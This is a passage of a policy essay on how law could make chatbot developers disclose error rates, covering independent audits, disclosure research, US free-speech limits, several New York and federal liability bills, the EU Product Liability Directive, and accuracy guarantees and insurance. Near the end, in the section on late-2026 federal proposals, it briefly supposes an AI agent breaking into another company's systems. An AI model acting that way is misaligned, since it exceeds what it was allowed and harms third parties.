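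Keeping the questions secret, replacing them after each round and drawing them from recent conversations would all make it harder for a developer to tune its system to the test. An outside auditor could also run the test through ordinary user accounts, so that the developer couldn't tell which questions were part of it. The EPA caught Hyundai and Kia overstating fuel economy in a similar way, by testing production cars itself.

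Outside auditors may be too lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Chatbot audits could use the same arrangement, but the auditors would need to understand the chatbot's subject, such as medicine or tax, as well as AI, and it may be hard to find enough of them.

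Averages are a harder problem, because a separate figure for drug doses can still hide a much higher error rate for children's doses. The regulator could require a separate line for any large group of questions with, say, three times the average error rate, much as Article 13 calls for performance figures on particular groups of people. This would work only if someone looked for the weak areas, and each extra line would make the label longer.

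### Whether anyone would use the figures

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure routinely fails. For a disclosure to work, people have to notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision, and most people don't complete all four steps. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others lawmakers require. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks helpful and costs the government almost nothing. They think simplifying the forms doesn't solve the problem, because the decisions themselves are complicated.

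Research on car buyers gives some support to doubts about how much detailed labels affect people's choices. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel (2019) gave car shoppers extra information about fuel costs, at dealerships and online, but this had no significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. The shoppers could already see the standard label, so the result suggests that adding detail wouldn't help much, not that the label is useless. Chatbot users also have far less reason to study a label than someone spending $40,000 on a car.

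I think this objection is largely right about a table of error rates beside a consumer chat box, but it is weaker for business buyers. A hospital choosing a chatbot can take months to decide, compare several suppliers and employ someone who understands confidence intervals. If it learns that a system gets 3% of drug doses seriously wrong, it can block those questions or have a pharmacist check the answers, and its patients benefit without reading the figures. The EU's duties are sensible in this respect because they require providers to give deployers the figures.

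People who use ChatGPT or Gemini at home have no purchasing department to protect them, but they could still benefit if journalists and comparison websites used the figures to embarrass the developers with the worst results. A developer could also turn a bad result on a subject into a short warning about that subject. The experiments on specific warnings suggest this would be more useful than a general warning.

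### Free-speech objections in the United States

A developer could also challenge a required label under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies say things. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

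The main dispute would be whether an error rate is uncontroversial. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed with the finding behind the warning. Developers could similarly argue that experts disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and that a government-mandated error rate would force them to endorse one side.

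Careful wording would weaken that argument. "This chatbot is unreliable on medical questions" is a judgment that a developer may reasonably dispute. "In the March 2027 federal test, 30 of 1,000 answers about drug doses contained a serious error" describes what happened in a named test, and the developer can add that it thinks the test is unfair. A short statement is also less burdensome than a warning that fills the screen. For its own purchases, the government could avoid most of the dispute by buying only from developers that supply the figures.

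## Rules that change what a disclosure does in court

Legislators who don't want to design a test for chatbots could let developers keep choosing their own wording, but change how it affects a lawsuit. In the invented example of a developer choosing between a general warning and a published error rate, the warning cost $0.5 million less, partly because users could recover only half of their losses. The table shows how three legal changes would alter the developer's total cost, in millions of dollars.

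| Rule | General warning | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| General warnings lose their force, and users who saw one recover three quarters of the harm | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| A safe harbour cuts the misstatement cost from 2.0 to 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Full strict liability | 8.0 | 7.5 |

All three changes make publishing the cheaper choice. But each result rests on assumptions that real laws and bills often don't meet.

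### Taking away the general warning as a defence

Developers would have less reason to prefer general warnings if those warnings no longer reduced what injured users could recover. New York State Senate bill S5668, *liability for false information provided by a chatbot* (2025), comes close to removing that advantage. Under the bill, a company that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative "may not disclaim liability" for materially misleading or incorrect information that causes a customer financial loss or other demonstrable harm. The company would also have to ensure that the chatbot's answers match its formal policies, which was the problem in the Air Canada case.

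The company owes nothing if it corrects the information and substantially repairs the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. Under this rule, Air Canada could have ended Moffatt's claim for about C$650. The rule would work for customers who complain, but most don't, and a company that repays only those who do has little reason to find out how often its chatbot is wrong.

S5668 excludes developers that only license their technology to others. It would probably cover OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT, but not as the supplier of a model behind an airline's chatbot.

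The bill stops a company from disclaiming liability, but a court could still treat a warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" as evidence of what the customer knew. In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, that evidence might show that the customer's reliance was unreasonable, and the company would win without a disclaimer. The bill's one clause about the effect of notices covers only notices that the chatbot is not human. To rule out this defense, legislators would have to specify that a general warning can't by itself make reliance unreasonable.

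The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, has the same gap. It would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive users' rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, which would threaten the $100 caps in developers' terms of service. It would also cover financial and reputational losses, so a user could sue over a bad tax answer as well as a wrong drug dose. But warnings would still count. The warning "can make mistakes" would probably fail the bill's test of adequacy, which requires sufficient information about foreseeable risks and safe use. However, developers would have no duty to warn adults about "open and obvious" risks, and they would surely argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. For users under 18, courts would presume that a risk is not obvious.

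The AI LEAD Act could also make it legally riskier to publish a reliability figure, even an honest one. It defines an express warranty as any "material, positive statement" about the product, without the usual exception for a seller's opinion or praise. "97% accurate" would qualify, and "highly reliable" might too, so vague praise would lose some of its advantage. It is unclear whether admitting a 3% error rate would count as a "positive" statement, because the word can mean either favourable or definite.

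Only general warnings should stop protecting developers in court. If specific warnings lost that effect too, developers might stop giving them. In Walters, ChatGPT's specific messages about what it couldn't do were useful to the reader, and the court counted them in OpenAI's favor. Kıyak's trial of ChatGPT's standard notice suggests that users would lose little if a few companies dropped their general warnings.

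The result in the example depends on this distinction. The figures of $6.0 million and $4.5 million assume that users who saw the published error rate still recover only half of their losses. If they also recover three quarters, publishing costs $6.0 million too, and the developer gains nothing by being informative. A law that denies every disclosure legal effect would compensate more people, but it would do much less to reward the more informative disclosure.

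New York has come closer to requiring general warnings than to limiting their effect in court. Its legislature passed *Requires warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (New York State Senate, 2025), which would have required every generative AI system to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. She objected that it would also have applied to artistic content that nobody takes as fact, and might have violated free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The veto may be no great loss for people who want better disclosure, because without an accompanying liability rule, the law would have let developers tell judges that the state had chosen their wording.

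S5668 has not left committee, and PRIA's bill tracker page, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, shows no action since January 2026. Some of the bill's provisions on companion chatbots became law through the 2025–26 state budget, but its ban on disclaiming liability for false information did not. The bill's sponsor announced the enacted provisions in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025).

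A related bill, S7263, advanced further but was narrowed. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* (2026) describes the original version, which would have let people sue for damages when a chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give. Senators amended it in May 2026. The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *imposing liability for damages caused by a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals* (2025), bars operators from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate professionals such as doctors or lawyers. Only the attorney general can enforce this, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and someone who just got bad medical advice would have no claim under the bill. Telling users that the chatbot isn't human is still no defence.

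LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the amended bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June. In August, Gonzalez introduced a new version, S10675, which is in the same committee. At the end of August, eleven months after senators filed the AI LEAD Act, PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* points out that the Act has also drawn a fairness objection, because it would apply to harm that occurred before it became law.

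### Protecting honest figures

A safe harbour instead reduces the legal risk of publishing a figure. In the example, cutting the chance of a misstatement finding from 20% to 4% lowers its expected cost from $2 million to $0.4 million, which makes publishing much cheaper than being vague.

This is the most robust of the three results. Publishing stays cheaper as long as the chance of being found to have made a misstatement is below 15%, so even a safe harbour that sometimes failed to protect the developer would be enough. If users ignored the figure and harm stayed at $8 million, publishing would still cost slightly less, at $3.9 million against $4.0 million. The same is true if the figure brought in no extra sales. If both happened, publishing would cost $4.9 million and the developer would go back to the general warning.

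California already has a narrow rule of this type. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects developers from the law's own penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, but not from a customer's lawsuit. It also doesn't cover statements about ordinary errors, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

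Still, legislators could borrow the wording for error rates because, unlike the safe harbour for companies' forecasts, it covers statements about the present. A developer would be protected if it could produce its test records and show that the test was reasonable for the use it described. Workado would not have been protected, since it advertised a figure for academic writing to people checking marketing copy.

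Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), offers developers far more. It would give them immunity from civil lawsuits over errors that occur while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using their system to serve a client. In return, a developer would have to do three things before release:

- publish a model card with its evaluation methods, performance metrics and the system's limitations
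- publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety
- give professionals clear documentation of known failure modes and suitable uses

Under the bill, a product makes an error whenever it fails at a task that it is "expressly or implicitly" presented as able to do. The immunity would therefore cover an honest accuracy figure that turned out to be wrong, but not fraud, recklessness or knowing misrepresentation.

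The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it learned on 1 January that its system was recommending adult doses for children, a doctor who relied on the system on 20 January would have no claim unless the developer had been reckless. After the deadline, the developer would lose its immunity only for harm that the missing update caused.

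The immunity goes well beyond the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose all the users in the example are professionals' clients. A developer that published would pay for testing, gain the extra sales and pay no claims, so it would end up $0.5 million ahead. The clients would suffer $6 million of harm and could recover none of it from the developer. With only a general warning, as at the starting point, $4 million of harm goes uncompensated. A safe harbour limited to misstatement claims would leave about $3 million uncompensated. Clients could still sue their doctor or lawyer, but that would shift the cost to someone who can't fix the model.

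A worse problem is that the documentation has to cover only "known" limitations. A developer that never tested its system on children's doses would have no limitations to disclose on that subject and could keep its immunity, unless a court thought that not testing was reckless. The model card standard is also circular. A card has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a developer doesn't have to publish error rates by subject if none of its peers do.

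Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that her bill doesn't give blanket immunity and that disclosure lets professionals make informed decisions about which tools to use. That argument has some force for a large hospital, which might notice that a model card has no figure for drug doses and choose another supplier, but a family doctor probably wouldn't. It would be better to amend the bill so that a developer gets protection only for the tasks it has tested, and only against claims that the disclosed figure was wrong.

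The RISE Act was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but that date passed without a vote. Policy Soup's bill tracker page, *RISE Act of 2025*, showed it still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. Even if the bill became law, it would not affect the notice under the chat box, because it doesn't cover people using a chatbot on their own.

### Making the wording matter less

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a third approach. Its main effect on disclosure is that a developer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't careless and said nothing false. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

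The directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Free chatbots count too if the company supplies them commercially, for example in exchange for personal data. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a new model version that substantially changes a chatbot will probably bring it under the new rules.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges can consider labels and instructions when deciding this, so a clear warning can affect what people are entitled to expect. But under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A manufacturer also can't limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so a $100 cap would not apply to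 a European user injured by a defective chatbot.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Ordinarily, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Suppose a chatbot gives a user in Lyon the wrong drug dose and she becomes ill. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on drug doses, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

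If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and good test records would be its best evidence.

Developers also have less reason to refuse to test. A developer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with existing scientific knowledge, though countries may withhold this defence. A developer that never looked for the defect can't use the defence if that knowledge would have allowed someone to find it. Wagner's complaint that liability rewards ignorance would be much weaker under such a rule.

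Developers have a serious counterargument that a wrong answer is information, not a product. The directive's recitals exclude information such as the content of e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

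A chatbot that gives the same advice closely resembles the newspaper, as it did the mushroom book in the United States. The better argument seems to be that the chatbot is different, because its software, which is now a product, produces the mistake itself, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's. A high error rate could then be the defect, as in an American product claim. No court has ruled on this argument under the new directive.

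The directive also leaves out many of the losses that chatbots cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or damaged reputations, so Moffatt and Wolf River Electric would gain nothing from it.

The costs of $8.0 million for a general warning and $7.5 million for a published rate apply only if the developer pays for all the harm. If a quarter of the harm is physical and fully recoverable, and users recover half of the rest, the developer pays for 62.5% of the harm. The general warning then costs $5.0 million and the published rate $5.25 million, so the vague option is again less expensive. The two cost the same when half the harm is physical, and above that share publishing costs less. A developer of a medical chatbot would therefore have a reason to publish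 the rate, but a developer of a tax chatbot would not.

Even under full strict liability, publishing leaves the developer only $0.5 million better off, and without the $1 million of extra sales it would leave the developer worse off. The example probably overstates the cost of misstatements in this case, though, because a user who has already recovered the whole loss has little left to claim for a wrong figure.

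If developers had to pay for harm regardless of what they wrote, they might block useful questions about health, and the rule could seem unfair when a user ignored a clear warning. The directive partly addresses this unfairness by letting courts reduce the compensation of someone whose own carelessness contributed to the damage. This also gives developers a reason to write specific warnings, since someone who ignored "do not use this for children's doses" has been much more careless than someone who ignored "can make mistakes". Blocking some questions is desirable if the answers are dangerous enough, but a developer that pays for injuries and can't charge for the benefits of good advice will probably block too much.

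For financial losses, Europeans still depend mostly on national law, such as the rules the court applied in Hamm. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation to fill the gap.

### Guarantees and insurance

A developer can also back its accuracy figure with a voluntary promise to pay if measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. Grossman thought that such guarantees reveal quality better than descriptions do.

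Suppose a developer guarantees a hospital that at most 3% of its chatbot's answers about drug doses contain a serious error. An independent tester grades 1,000 randomly chosen answers each quarter. If the developer had to pay whenever the tester found more than 30 errors, a chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 3% would fail about 45% of the time by chance. So the contract sets the trigger for a $1 million payment at 45 errors.

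| True error rate | Chance of paying each quarter | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6% | $6,000 |
| 4% | 23% | $230,000 |
| 6% | 98% | $980,000 |

An honest developer can offer this guarantee at very little cost, while one whose chatbot makes twice as many errors would lose almost $4 million a year. The hospital therefore learns something from the offer before anyone runs a test. The guarantee is weak in the middle row, where a developer whose chatbot is a third worse than promised would usually pay nothing for the quarter.

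An insurer can back such a promise. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy for chatbot errors with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla assesses the system first, and the policy pays out if the system later performs worse than it did in that assessment, so one wrong answer about a refund is not enough to trigger a payout. An insurer has a strong reason to test carefully, because it loses money if the figure is too optimistic. It can also charge less for a system that has been tested well.

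AI is difficult to insure because a faulty model update can produce the same error for thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas a fire in one factory doesn't make another factory burn. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If insurers won't take the risk, few start-ups could afford to offer meaningful guarantees.

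A large developer can bear the risk of an accuracy guarantee without an insurer if the payment for missing it is capped. Cloud computing companies already cap their payments for downtime. Amazon, for instance, gives customers of its main cloud computing service a 10% credit if the service is available for less than 99.99% of a month, and its terms make the credit the customer's only remedy. Companies are evidently willing to publish a precise reliability figure when they know in advance what missing it will cost. Errors are harder to count than minutes of downtime, so an accuracy guarantee also needs an agreed test and a neutral grader.

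A guarantee replaces the uncertain misstatement cost in the cost formula with a fixed price. Publishing the error rate then costs less than the general warning if premiums and payouts total less than $1.5 million. This works only if the contract makes the payout the sole remedy, since otherwise the guarantee is an extra cost. Some of the misstatement risk would remain, because a contract can't bind regulators or people like Walters who never signed it.

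Guarantees would mostly help business customers. Someone using a free chatbot has no contract worth enforcing, and a hospital's agreement with a developer may be confidential. A legislature could require developers to publish any accuracy level they guarantee, although some would then stop offering guarantees.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Congress has recently become much more active on AI, but mainly on other dangers. The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would clearly cover an AI agent that broke into another company's systems. A user who acted on a wrong answer probably wouldn't count as a third party, so the draft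 gives developers little reason to describe ordinary errors differently.

The draft has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, also focus on evaluating advanced models and blocking dangerous ones, but neither is law. Trahan has separately drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

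The American bills that haven't passed will lapse when the legislative sessions end, on 31 December in New York and on 3 January 2027 in Congress, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. By then the EU's directive will have applied for less than a month.
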